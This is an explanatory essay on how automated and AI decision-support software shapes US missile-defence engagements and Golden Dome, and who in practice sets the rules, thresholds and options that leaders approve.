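# AI decision support in military command: who decides when missile defence runs at machine speed

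## How a missile-defence decision is made and who takes part

Missile defence means detecting, tracking and destroying missiles in flight before they reach their targets. These missiles range from short-range rockets to intercontinental ballistic missiles, and all of them arrive within minutes, so armed forces long ago gave much of the calculation to computers. Software that sorts information or recommends actions to a person who keeps the formal power to decide is called a decision support system. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems to the 1970s. The early ones ran on decision trees that programmers wrote by hand, while newer ones use patterns learned from large volumes of data.

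One American system shows in some detail how people and software divide the work. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense exists to stop intercontinental missiles. Its interceptors stand in underground silos in Alaska and California, and each carries a "kill vehicle" that steers into the incoming warhead above the atmosphere and destroys it by collision. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-27.3* (2019), a manual for the soldiers who operate the system, contains an example engagement in fourteen steps. (An engagement is the firing of a weapon at one particular target.)

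### One missile, from launch to intercept

The first sign of a launch is the heat of the missile's engines, which infrared satellites detect against the cooler Earth. The satellites send their data to a ground station, which reports the place and time of launch and a first estimate of where the missile will land. In the Army's sequence, nobody has to approve the alert before it goes to the crews. People shaped this step years earlier, when engineers decided how strong a signal must be before the system reports a launch. This is an example of a threshold, the level at which a system raises an alarm, recommends firing or fires. Later steps in the chain also use thresholds.

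Radars then track the object. Some are close to the launching country, some are on Navy ships, and some are large fixed installations in places such as Alaska, Greenland and northern England. The fire control software merges their reports into a state vector, six numbers that describe where the object is, where it is heading and how fast. It uses these to predict the point of impact, and the prediction improves with each additional radar. A soldier watches the sensors and talks to the people who run them. Sheely's *Missile defense crew recounts intercontinental ballistic missile target flight test intercept* describes the May 2017 test in which the system hit a mock intercontinental missile for the first time. During that test, the officer in this role told the crew of a seagoing radar to begin their launch procedures.

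Classification means determining whether the missile threatens anything the system protects, and which object in the approaching cluster is the warhead rather than a decoy or debris. To assess the threat, the software checks whether the predicted impact point falls inside a "defended area", a region that planners entered beforehand using a list of assets that commanders had ranked. If it does, the software puts the system on alert and notifies every component, though the crew can also do this by hand. The crew then judges whether the missile meets the engagement criteria written in advance by U.S. Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending the American homeland. Radars help identify the warhead, but the kill vehicle makes the final identification much later.

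The hard part of defending against aircraft and shorter-range missiles is telling friend from enemy, and American doctrine lets a machine do even this alone. Patriot, the Army's mobile air-defence missile, and Navy ships with the Aegis combat system both have an automatic identification function. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Countering Air and Missile Threats* (2017) describes it as having "no man in the loop". The Joint Chiefs say it saves work and time in a crowded sky, but it can also lead a unit to fire on its own side or on civilians, or to fail to fire on an enemy.

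In the Army's example, the crew director requests permission to fire at the sixth step, as soon as the crew judges that the criteria are met. The software has not yet cued the remaining radars, and nobody has decided how many interceptors to use. The "weapons release authority", whoever holds the right to release these interceptors, answers the request, and a missile defence officer at Northern Command passes the answer down. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, this right comes from the President. The authority must approve firing at each incoming missile separately. The order is given by voice, and the interceptors cannot launch until it arrives.

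The software initially sets how many interceptors to fire and at what interval, based on a battle plan. The plan specifies the defended area, the cut-offs and thresholds that govern how many interceptors each threat receives, further limits on how the system may engage, and a reserve that it may not use. Planners derive the plan from the commander's intent and, because time is short, set a minimum number of interceptors per engagement in advance. The crew checks the allocation for each threat and can change it, for instance to save interceptors for a second wave, since the software counts only the missiles it can already track. KUAC's *Greely's missile defense soldiers ready 24/7* describes a drill at Fort Greely, Alaska, in which the crew used two interceptors, one from each site, against a missile bound for Los Angeles.

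Once the crew has permission, the software times the launch. It may wait for a sharper radar picture if the interceptors can still reach the missile later. It then sends instructions to the radars and communication sites and gives the interceptor its targeting data. The interceptor leaves the silo shortly afterwards. The main power people still have is to stop the engagement. "Cease fire" ends the firing sequence against a target but lets interceptors already in flight continue. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that requires the crew to prevent even those interceptors from hitting, if that is technically possible.

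The kill vehicle separates from its booster, checks its position by the stars, receives two updates from the ground and picks out the warhead with its own sensors and algorithms. No person takes part in that choice during the interception. Engineers decided how the vehicle would choose when they wrote the software, and testers approved that method when they accepted the software.

The last step is assessment. A radar may report whether the intercept succeeded, if someone has tasked it to check, and the cycle repeats until no threats remain or the interceptors run out. When many missiles arrive together, there may be no time to check before firing again. That is one reason to fire several interceptors at the outset, which makes the response depend less on the crew's judgement of the first shot and more on a salvo-size rule that planners wrote in peacetime.

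### Where advice turns into a decision

On paper, decision support systems are clearly distinct from autonomous weapons. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) adopts the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision support system only processes data for a person who will decide. Its tasks range from simple ones, such as calculating an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, to ambitious ones, such as proposing targets, as the U.S. military's Maven Smart System does. American policy makes the same distinction. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) notes that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, covers fully and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets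 or ranks courses of action.

A change of setting determines whether Patriot's software advises its operators or acts on its own judgement. The software judges which aircraft and missiles are hostile and in what order to engage them, and it shows the result to the operators. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* describes two modes for what happens next. In one, the system waits for the operator to command each engagement, an arrangement known as a human in the loop. In the other, the system carries out the engagements itself unless the operator overrides them, which is known as a human on the loop. The software may rank the targets identically in both modes.

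The label can also vary between tasks within a single system. Jones, Kress and colleagues (2020), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Air and Missile Defense (AMD)*, a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School, break an engagement into 17 functions, from collecting data to authorising a second shot. They draw on earlier research in which each function has its own level of automation and the system has no overall level. By that reasoning, the midcourse system keeps a person in the loop for permission to fire and on the loop for the number of interceptors, but involves no one when the kill vehicle chooses among objects in space. According to the U.S. Army manual, the fire control was "designed to operate autonomously", and the practice of letting it run while crews step in where needed, which the Army calls management by exception, grew out of a wish to keep humans in the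 loop. Northern Command also uses the same software as a decision aid, while the Army's crews use it to give fire orders, so it falls on both sides of the policy line.

Time pressure blurs the line further. If a console recommends firing and gives the operator eight seconds to respond, the operator formally decides but has no time to consult another radar, check whether an airliner has strayed off course or find out why the software ranked this track first. The operator can agree, or can refuse without much of a reason to give. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it", and a short deadline leaves the operator no time to look beyond that structure.

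Jones and colleagues go further for a ship under fire from several missiles. They suggest that, as a last resort, the decision aid might engage without a human once certain preset gates have passed and the operator has done nothing. The weapon could then fire because the operator did not respond, and the decision support system would have become an autonomous one with no change to its hardware.

Human approval can still have value when decisions are this fast. An operator who knows something the software does not, perhaps that a friendly aircraft has a broken transponder, can refuse a launch even in a few seconds. The value of this veto depends on that extra knowledge and on whether the operator's training and orders make refusal a real option. Wood and colleagues would also object to treating all these systems alike, since they hold that a criticism of one type of military AI often fails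 against another. Their warning is fair for software that summarises intelligence over several days, but it applies less to fire control, where the same program advises and launches.

### The people involved

The authority to fire interceptors in defence of the American homeland comes from the political leader. The President and the Secretary of Defense can also approve firing guidance in advance. This is a form of pre-delegation, in which a leader grants authority before a crisis and others may then use it without asking again.

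The senior commander below them, at U.S. Northern Command, issues the engagement criteria and the intent that the battle plan must express. Under the 2019 arrangements, the interceptor crews reported day to day to another headquarters and came under Northern Command only for combat. Northern Command announced that they have been fully under its command since October 2023.

The operators are a crew of five soldiers: a director, a deputy, two operations officers (one for current and one for future operations) and a readiness officer. Sheely reports that crews in Colorado and Alaska duplicate each other and that soldiers must score at least 90 per cent in training to qualify. The director speaks to higher headquarters and is fully responsible for what the crew does. A Patriot crew is smaller. In class slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), one officer identifies the target and decides whether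 to fire, and an assistant fires the missile.

Staff officers work between the commander and the crew. Some relay requests and orders during an engagement. Before it, planners turn the commander's intent into settings, and military lawyers advise on the rules. A commander may want to "protect the cities first", but the fire-control system needs a region, a ranking and a number of interceptors per threat, so whoever supplies these settings has to interpret the order.

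The Missile Defense Agency, the programme office for American missile defence, develops and tests the equipment. Contractors build much of it, and some also work in the units that run it. Neither the agency nor the contractors can order a launch, but they decide what the software can do, what the tests cover and what an operator sees on the screen. At the 2017 test, developers and agency staff were in the room with the crew, although one crew member recalled that the soldiers stayed focused on the task. The term "technical adviser" covers anyone in uniform, in government or in a company whose specialist knowledge shapes what a system does or how leaders interpret its output, including planners who choose the settings and engineers who write the code.

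### Three decisions that people confuse

Firing an interceptor, setting the rules for firing and going to war are separate decisions. People who argue about machines "deciding on war" often confuse the three.

The decision to fire one interceptor is narrow, since it concerns an object already in flight and most of the relevant facts are physical. Even so, for air and missile defence in general, the Joint Chiefs of Staff divide it into three authorities, which cover identifying the object, preparing to engage it (for example, by sending a fighter to intercept it or pointing a battery at it), and engaging it. The Joint Chiefs say a commander may delegate the first two to a local unit and keep the third to reduce the risk that a lower command accidentally escalates a conflict.

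Different people set the rules, and they work more slowly. Rules of engagement are orders, issued in advance, on when forces may fire and at what targets. The Secretary of Defense approves the standing set, commanders can ask for additions that suit their mission, and lawyers check the drafts against American and international law. The rules can settle large questions long before anyone sees a missile. For instance, they may permit a commander to cross a national border under stated conditions. A leader who signs such rules decides about many future shots without knowing the circumstances of any of them.

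Going to war, or retaliating, means using force against the country that launched. American doctrine treats long-range attack as a separate mission from missile defence, and an order to fire an interceptor does not authorise a strike on anyone. The two decisions also depend on different kinds of evidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions about human behaviour, which lack accurate models and direct observations. Calculating where a missile will land relies on physical laws, while working out why a government launched it and what that government will do next requires judgements about human behaviour. Software's success at the first task is not evidence that it can do the second.

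The confusion is understandable, however, because the infrared satellites that cue the interceptors also belong to the network that warns national leaders of an attack. An error in the satellite data can therefore lead to a wasted interceptor, and it can also reach a President who is weighing retaliation.

### The worry about who decides

The chain and the list of people suggest a gap between the person with the right to decide and the people whose choices settle what happens. A leader approves rules months ahead, staff and engineers turn them into thresholds and code, and a crew confirms the result in the time that remains. Plans such as Golden Dome, the American programme for a layered defence with interceptors in orbit, would leave the crew less time. The fear is that real control then passes to a small number of unelected technical advisers whom few outsiders could name, while the leader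 remains formally in charge and takes the blame. This may not happen, since the leader may govern quite well through rules, and software may allow more people to contribute to the decision. Either way, we need to know who in fact decides when a missile-defence system fires and what kind of oversight would keep that person answerable for it.

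## The case for machine speed under rules that leaders set in advance

Supporters of automated missile defence argue that the leader decides by approving the rules in advance, and that software firing under those rules carries out that decision. Requiring a separate approval for every shot could make the leader lose control in a large attack, because missiles would land while crews waited for permission.

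General Michael Guetlein, who leads Golden Dome, described such an arrangement at an Air and Space Forces Association conference on 14 September 2026. He said that the system's command and control (the people, rules and equipment through which commanders direct forces) could be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and rely increasingly on automation as the threat speeds up. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026) quote these words in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* and accept them, within limits, because no human chain of command could act on thousands of tracks in the time a hypersonic attack allows. Guetlein had also called for a shield that is "layered, integrated, and automated" in April, as Edwards reported in *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (2026).

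Major General Mark Piper is deputy director of operations at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air and missile attack. He argues, according to La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense*, that regional defence must move from isolated systems that depend on decisions at human speed to an automated network that detects threats and responds in milliseconds. A person takes roughly a fifth of a second just to react to a light, so nobody could approve a response within milliseconds. But firing may not need to be that fast, because a long-range missile's engines burn for minutes and the delays that matter come from voice requests, relays and approvals. A target of milliseconds makes more sense for passing a track from one radar to another system's launcher.

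People who favour automation disagree about how much to leave to the crew. Lisa Porter, a former deputy under secretary of defense for research and engineering, says the timelines require command and control with no human input, as Sherman reported in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* (2025). Wald, a speaker quoted by Defense One (2025), would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. Software would recommend intercepts, and the team needed to fire would shrink from a dozen people to two. Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, wants humans in the loop at first but expects them eventually to start the loop and then stand outside it, according to Barrett (2026) in *‘It’s not science fiction’*. All of these plans require someone to decide beforehand what the system may shoot at, but they differ in whether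 anyone can still stop it.

In his written *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein, Director of Golden Dome for America* (2026), Guetlein also told senators that the shield would "expand decision space" and give the President "real options in crisis and conflict". His reasoning seems to be that automating interception leaves the President more time for the graver decision about retaliation. A President who expects the interceptors to stop a small attack has less reason to strike back before the missiles land. That benefit depends on the defence working and on the President having good reason to think it will.

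### Why supporters want software to allocate the interceptors

Allocating interceptors is seldom difficult in the present defence of the American homeland. In April 2026, Assistant Secretary Marc Berkowitz described that defence to the Senate Armed Services Committee as a single layer designed against a small attack from North Korea (*To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities*, 2026). More missiles and more layers would make allocation harder.

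If 5 missiles are approaching and the defender must assign each of 10 interceptors to one of them, there are 5 to the power of 10, or 9,765,625, possible allocations. If the defender may also hold interceptors back, each one has six options instead of five, and the total passes 60 million. With 200 interceptors and 100 missiles, the number of allocations has 401 digits.

Interceptors in orbit make the problem harder. Gopalaswamy and Dant point out that each has a single shot and can reach a missile only during the boost phase, the first minutes of flight while the engines burn, and only if its orbit brings it within range. A large attack would involve hundreds of launches, and many of the missiles would each be within reach of several interceptors. A person or a machine has to choose which interceptor takes which missile, which missiles to leave for later layers of defence, and which apparent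 launches are decoys or debris.

People can sometimes solve the problem despite the size of these numbers. If the 10 interceptors are identical, all that matters is how many go to each missile, and there are only 1,001 ways to divide them. If the missiles are identical too, there are only 30, and most people would soon settle on the best one, which is two interceptors per missile. The problem becomes harder when the interceptors differ in position, time left and chance of hitting each target. Moving one then changes the best use of the others, and nobody can compare thousands of such changes in a few seconds. A computer can quickly check ten million allocations, but it cannot check them all when their number has 401 digits. For problems of that size, engineers write shortcuts that find a good allocation without proving it is the best.

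The software also needs a definition of "best". A simple one is the expected number of missiles stopped. If each interceptor hits half the time, one has a 50 per cent chance of stopping a missile, two have a 75 per cent chance, and *n* have a chance of 1 − 0.5ⁿ. Firing two interceptors at each of the five missiles therefore stops 3.75 missiles on average, while firing all ten at one missile stops just under one.

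A second definition takes account of what each missile would destroy. Planners give every threatened place a weight, *w*, and the software looks for the allocation with the highest total:

w₁(1 − 0.5ⁿ¹) + w₂(1 − 0.5ⁿ²) + … + w₅(1 − 0.5ⁿ⁵)

Here *n*1 is the number of interceptors sent at the first missile, *n*2 the number sent at the second, and so on. Suppose one missile is heading for a city with a weight of 10 and the other four are heading for airfields with a weight of 1 each. The best allocation now sends five interceptors at the missile heading for the city, two at one of the others and one at each of the remaining three. The chance that the city is hit falls from one in four to one in 32, but the defence stops about 3.2 missiles on average instead of 3.75, so the airfields take more damage.

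No calculation can settle whether a city is worth ten airfields. On this view, the leader should make that judgement, and can do so in peacetime, with advice and without time pressure. The existing system already works partly this way, since commanders rank the places it defends before any attack.

The leader would also need to know the assumptions behind the result. The sums above treat each shot as independent, so that one interceptor's miss does not change the next one's chance of hitting. But if a decoy fools one kill vehicle, it may fool all those running the same software, and five shots may protect the city little better than one. A leader who approves the plan because of the "one in 32" figure is relying on an engineer's estimate as well as on the weights.

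### Precedents, and the cost of waiting

Automatic missile defence is decades old. The Phalanx gun, which US Navy ships have carried since 1980, can search for, track and fire on incoming missiles by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic. Patriot also has an automatic mode. Supporters infer that armed forces already accept letting machines fire under rules set by humans, and that Golden Dome would extend this practice.

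The precedent is good for the last line of defence around a ship or a base but weaker for the defence of a whole country. Phalanx protects one ship against missiles at close range, so its crew can see roughly what it will fire at and switch it off when the danger has passed. The Ground-based Midcourse Defense, which protects the whole country, still requires a spoken order for each incoming missile. Golden Dome would bring Phalanx's way of operating to national missile defence, where the United States has so far kept a person in the loop.

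Most missile defence targets, including ballistic missiles, hypersonic gliders and cruise missiles, are unmanned, so an interceptor that hits the right object kills no one on board. Many objections to autonomous weapons concern machines that choose which people to kill, and these objections are much weaker when the machine destroys a warhead in space. They still matter somewhat where missiles fly in the same airspace as crewed aircraft.

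Supporters also say that deciding too late amounts to deciding not to defend. Gopalaswamy and Dant give two examples. On 28 January 2024, an attack drone reached Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, as a friendly drone was returning. Troops at the base fired no interceptor, and the drone killed three soldiers and wounded more than 40. The month before, drones had flown over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 nights in a row. Personnel there detected the drones but could not tell their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act.

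These cases support rules written in advance more than they support machine speed. Seventeen nights is ample time for a general or a President to decide, but Langley had no rule for who could act and when. At Tower 22 the difficulty was telling an enemy drone from a friendly one. Faster software would have helped only if it could tell them apart better than the crew did, and software that did so badly might have shot down the returning drone.

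Gopalaswamy and Dant's model for acting at machine speed under preset rules is Israel's Home Front Command, which warns civilians of attack. A radar detection can set off a public warning within seconds, with no human in the chain, because the command wrote the rules beforehand and has rehearsed them against thousands of real launches. Gopalaswamy and Dant want the same discipline for Golden Dome's orbital interceptors.

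The comparison shows that a government can let a rule make an urgent public decision and still take responsibility for the result. But a false siren only sends people to a shelter temporarily, whereas a false launch may destroy something irreplaceable. Israel has also had thousands of attacks from which to learn how its rules work. Nobody has seen a mass attack with intercontinental missiles, so the rules for one would have to come from simulations, staged tests and the assumptions of the people who design both.

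The Space Review's *Decisions without deciders* argues that software already carries out a growing share of decisions in space operations within milliseconds, using rules written months earlier, before any accountable person can reconstruct what happened. A supporter of preset rules can reply that whoever signed the rule is accountable. That reply works only if investigators can later establish which rule the software applied and what data it had. Otherwise, the leader could blame the software and the engineers could blame the rule.

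### Defence can do harm too

Interceptors can hit airliners or friendly aircraft, as air defences have done by mistake in the past, and the case so far leaves out this risk. The risk varies with the layer of defence. Interceptions above the atmosphere happen far higher than any airliner flies, but a system that stops cruise missiles has to distinguish them from aircraft at similar heights and speeds. Golden Dome's planners intend it to make both kinds of interception.

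Rules can deal with part of this. They could allow automatic fire only at objects on a ballistic path, or only above a certain height, and require a person's approval wherever aircraft may be flying. They could allow automatic fire more widely once the authorities had closed the airspace. A leader would then automate only some layers of the shield, which is easier to justify than using one setting for all of them.

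The boost phase is harder because the interceptor has to strike while the rocket is still climbing, perhaps over the country that launched it. A rocket carrying a satellite or astronauts can look much like a missile during this phase. If the software mistook one for a missile, the United States would destroy another country's spacecraft, possibly with people on board, and that country might well treat it as an armed attack.

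Objects in orbit raise a similar danger. An interceptor that can hit a rising missile may also be able to hit a satellite. Air Force Secretary Troy Meink confirmed on the same day as Guetlein's speech that the United States has weapons in orbit to defend its forces against hostile action, and La Nación reports that the Space Force describes these capabilities as both offensive and defensive. A rival whose satellite passes close to an American interceptor therefore cannot be sure what the interceptor is for. If software on either side fired first then, it could start a war that no leader had chosen. Leaders could forbid automatic fire at anything in orbit, but an enemy could then attack the interceptors before anyone had permission to protect them.

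The balance between the two kinds of error changes once a war begins, which gives supporters a better argument than the claim that mistakes will be rare, and lends some support to Guetlein's sliding scale. For example, sensors might raise a false alarm for one in every 1,000 harmless events and catch 99 per cent of real attacks. If there is one attack among 10,000 harmless events, there are about ten false alarms for each real one, and automatic fire would usually be a mistake. If there are 100 attacks among the same number of harmless events, the sensors detect about 99 of them and still raise only about ten false alarms. Waiting for a person to check each alarm then does more harm than before.

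By the same arithmetic, the sliding scale is most dangerous in a crisis before anyone has fired, when leaders fear an attack and may want more automation but nearly every alarm is still false. Gopalaswamy and Dant ask what the system would do with a track that looks like both a launch and debris, and what would happen if an adversary had learned what makes the Americans raise the level of automation. Such an adversary could deliberately trigger the change, for instance to make the defence waste interceptors on decoys. Both writers strongly support Golden Dome, but they regard these questions, and the question of who may raise the level at all, as matters of authority that doctrine and law must settle.

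### Golden Dome in late 2026

President Trump ordered the programme in January 2025, and its main parts are satellites that track missiles, several layers of interceptors and a command-and-control network that links them. Guetlein testified that it would cost about $185 billion through 2035, of which Congress had appropriated roughly $22.9 billion by April 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated more than $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Guetlein replied in May that this estimate did not reflect "what we're building", according to Defense Daily's *NORTHCOM’s JTF-Gold Helping Set Up Defensive Cyber for Golden Dome*. The two figures cover different periods and, if Guetlein is right, different designs, so comparing them is a poor way to judge whether the programme is over budget.

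Funding for the next stage is uncertain. For fiscal year 2027 the administration asked for only $400 million through the ordinary budget and another $17.12 billion through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending by a simple majority. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, and Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump’s $1.5 trillion defense budget to be blocked by democrats* listed Golden Dome among the plans now at risk. Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill as Rogers doubts $350B reconciliation* (2026).

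The Senate's Republican appropriators have tried to keep part of the request. Their draft bill would move $9.4 billion for Golden Dome into the ordinary budget, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* calculates that this is about $8.1 billion less than the administration wanted. The draft is not law, and the committee had not scheduled a debate on it when The Vanguard USA published *Senate Bill Gives Space Force $54.8B, Below $59.1B Request* (2026). A stopgap measure funds the government until 11 December, and the White House has asked Congress to allow $5 billion more for Golden Dome under such a measure, according to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*.

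The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations* calls the Golden Dome shield expensive, ineffective and destabilising, and cites an estimate that the United States has spent around $500 billion on ballistic missile defence over seven decades with little to show for it. Airforce Technology's *US midterms* predicts that Congress will scale the programme back or rename it. Even then, missile defence would probably still require fast decisions, since Patriot and ship defences already do.

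Contracts have moved faster than the budget. The Missile Defense Agency has qualified more than 2,400 companies to compete for work under an agreement called SHIELD, capped at $151 billion. The Space Force has made 20 agreements, worth up to $3.2 billion, with 12 companies for the interceptors in orbit. It plans to demonstrate a first capability connected to the wider system in 2028, though this would not yet be a shield over the country. Seck reported in *Golden Dome has 'pathways to pivot' if delays arise, general says* (2026) that Guetlein has separately promised senators an operational capability by mid-2028.

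The software that would make or recommend the allocations is one of the less visible parts. Guetlein named command and control as the top priority for 2026 and described it as a "glue layer" over the existing tactical systems, according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome Director Outlines Priorities Through 2027*. A coalition of companies is building it. The first large tests checked this software and the links between sensors and weapons, DefenseScoop reported in *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

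Yet Gopalaswamy and Dant searched the contract awards and found none for the rule that connects sensor to shooter, a model for rehearsing that rule or a test to prove it. The government, they write, "has not yet bought the decision". The coalition's work may cover some of this, and secrecy in the programme makes it hard for outsiders to check. But building software that can apply a rule is a different job from writing the rule, which the Army seems to have recognised early. In March 2025 it planned to define what human operators do at each terminal before working out which data an automated version would need, according to Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025).

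Leaders may have longer to write those rules than the talk of milliseconds suggests. Guetlein said on 17 September that the first stage, due by 2028, would protect against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", with the full system following by 2035. Defense Daily infers that the 2028 version could be little more than the existing interceptors in Alaska with some changes, plus Patriot and other batteries and extra protection for Washington and the headquarters that runs the nuclear forces. A crew facing a handful of missiles from a rogue state could still ask permission to engage each one, much as it does today. A decapitation attack is different, even with very few missiles, because it aims to kill the national leadership, and the crew might be waiting for permission from one of the leaders under attack.

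## The case that a few technical advisers come to decide

The argument for preset rules depends on leaders understanding what the rules they sign will do. Critics think leaders approve settings they cannot judge, and that control then passes to the engineers, planners and contractors who can. The two best-known statements of this worry date from the winter of 1960–61, when governments were spending heavily on nuclear missiles that few politicians could assess.

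### Snow and Eisenhower

C. P. Snow, a British novelist who had trained as a physicist and worked in the civil service, gave three lectures at Harvard and published them in 1961 as *Science and Government*. He argued that in advanced industrial societies a handful of men make the gravest choices in secret. His examples included the British and American decisions to start work on the atom bomb and the American and Soviet choices about intercontinental missiles, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960). The blog Chicago Boyz quotes him as adding that these choices are made, "at least in legal form", by men who cannot know at first hand what the choices depend on. A minister has the legal right to decide but relies on someone who knows, or claims to know, the relevant facts.

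Snow's main illustration was a quarrel between the scientists Henry Tizard and Frederick Lindemann. The historian Geoffrey Barraclough retold it in *Salesmen in Power* (1961), his review of the book for The Spectator. From 1935 Tizard argued for radar as the backbone of British air defence. Lindemann promoted other inventions, such as bombing aircraft from the air, and his fellow scientists overruled him. When Churchill became prime minister in 1940, Lindemann came to power with him and Tizard lost his position. Lindemann then backed a plan to make Germany surrender by bombing its people out of their homes. In Snow's account, Tizard and the physicist Patrick Blackett separately checked Lindemann's estimate of how many houses the bombers could destroy and found it five or six times too high, but their calculations did not change the policy.

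Lindemann lost the first argument to scientists who could check his claims, but won the second because Churchill trusted him and could not easily judge between two sets of calculations. Snow simplified the case, however. The Air Ministry had ordered attacks on German cities in February 1942, some weeks before Lindemann sent Churchill his figures, so he may have supplied a reason for a policy the government had already chosen. Snow himself conceded that the opponents of bombing "had nothing so simple and unified" to offer in its place.

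Time reported that Snow wanted more scientists in government. In his third lecture, he also called for an "open politics" that would not leave the public at the mercy of secret committees and weapons salesmen (Snow 1961, *The Lesson for today*). Barraclough doubted that more scientists would help. He wrote that plenty of people without scientific training had questioned the bombing, and that scientists throughout the government would not have prevented the Suez invasion of 1956. He thought the danger came from the "operator", someone good at putting a complicated proposal in a form that sells. The Spectator (1962) complained that gossip about the two men had distracted from Snow's general question of whether any one scientist should be a government's supreme scientific adviser.

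President Eisenhower gave his farewell address on 17 January 1961, about seven weeks after Snow's first lecture. Besides the well-known phrase "military-industrial complex", the National Archives transcript, *President Dwight D. Eisenhower's Farewell Address (1961)*, contains a warning that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Eisenhower also warned of the opposite danger, that federal money would come to dominate the nation's scholars. Governments depend on experts for knowledge and also provide many of them with their income. He gave no example of an elite capturing a policy, so the address is evidence that an experienced president was worried about capture, but not that it had happened. Snow's remedy of more scientists in government could have increased the influence Eisenhower feared.

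### The engineers and the people who install the systems

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, makes the modern version of this case in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The two black boxes are the secrecy of national security work and AI itself, whose workings are hard to interpret. In *Losing public law values*, an excerpt published by the Miller Center, she argues that as AI spreads through security agencies, power will shift from lawyers and policymakers to engineers. The engineers may have no training in law or policy, yet they put values into the software when they decide "what outcomes to prioritize".

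Deeks doubts that senior officials can supervise this work. She cites interviews by the staff of the National Security Commission on AI, a body that Congress created, in which many officials freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts. She also quotes Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, who observes that senior officials make decisions about technologies that did not exist when they were educated, and that most never catch up. The commission closed in 2021, before chatbots made AI familiar, so officials may know more now, but using a chatbot teaches them little about fire-control software.

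The group includes more than engineers. In *Integrators at War*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025) describe "integrators", who fit an AI system into an existing organisation and translate between its developers and the leaders who use it. The paper concerns decisions to go to war, but the planners who turn a commander's intent into missile-defence settings do similar work. Developers often know little about military affairs and leaders often know little about AI, so integrators have to understand both. Leaders also may not know what they want from such a system beyond good advice, so other people have to specify what "good" means.

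According to Müller and colleagues, integrators' bargaining power comes mostly from the fact that nobody can put the system into use without them. The three researchers say it is largely an open question whether integrators could use this power to change decisions about war. Most people do not notice integrators while the work goes well, and when it goes badly people tend to blame the design or the user.

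These arguments suggest that technical advisers can gain control without disobeying anyone. They can set the thresholds, choose which options a leader sees, interpret the output, and hold secret information that others cannot check.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold for firing can look like a technical setting, but it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose sensors detect an object that has a probability *p* of being a missile. Call the cost of a false engagement, in which the system fires at something harmless, C1. Call the cost of a missed missile C2. If the system fires, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1, since firing does harm only when the object is harmless. If the system holds fire, the expected cost is *p* × C2. Firing is therefore right when

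(1 − *p*) × C1 < *p* × C2

which rearranges to

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The threshold depends only on how bad a missed missile is compared with a false engagement. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1 per cent. If it is 9 times as bad, the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

This difference can decide whether a system fires at all. In the earlier example, with about ten false alarms for each real one, any given alarm had roughly a 9 per cent chance of being real. A system with a threshold of 1 per cent would fire at every such alarm, while one with a threshold of 10 per cent would fire at none. The two systems have the same sensors and data and differ only in the threshold. Whoever enters the ratio behind that threshold makes a political judgement about how much risk to airliners, or of a war over another country's spacecraft, the nation should accept to protect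 a city.

An engineer can make this judgement without noticing. If she picks a 1 per cent threshold because it worked well in simulations, she has treated a missed missile as 99 times as bad as a false engagement, even if nobody discussed how the two errors compare. The formula is ordinary decision theory, and its use here is an inference about how a missile-defence system might work. It illustrates Deeks's claim that engineers embed values when they choose which outcomes to prioritise.

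Technical estimates change the threshold too. The 1 per cent figure is correct only if an interceptor always hits. If it hits half the time, firing at a real missile prevents only half the expected damage, and the threshold rises to about 2 per cent. The probability *p* may also be wrong. If the software reports 10 per cent for objects that turn out to be missiles only 1 per cent of the time, it will fire too often, whatever ratio the leader chose. Engineers can normally correct such an error by comparing the software's estimates with what happened, but large missile attacks are so rare that the engineers would have to rely mostly on tests and simulations.

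A leader could take back much of this control by setting the ratio personally. This is plausible, since commanders already rank the places that the American system defends. But few politicians would want to put in writing how many airliners a city is worth. If they don't set the ratio, a planner or an engineer has to.

### Choosing the options and explaining the output

Leaders usually choose from a list that someone else has drawn up. An article in War on the Rocks about AI in targeting describes a "triage trap", in which software narrows the options before a commander sees any of them. If a program scores 40 plans and displays the best three, the commander can choose freely among those three, but the people who designed the scoring have in effect rejected the other 37. They may have done so without favouring any plan, since leaving one consideration out of the score is enough to keep a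 good plan off the screen.

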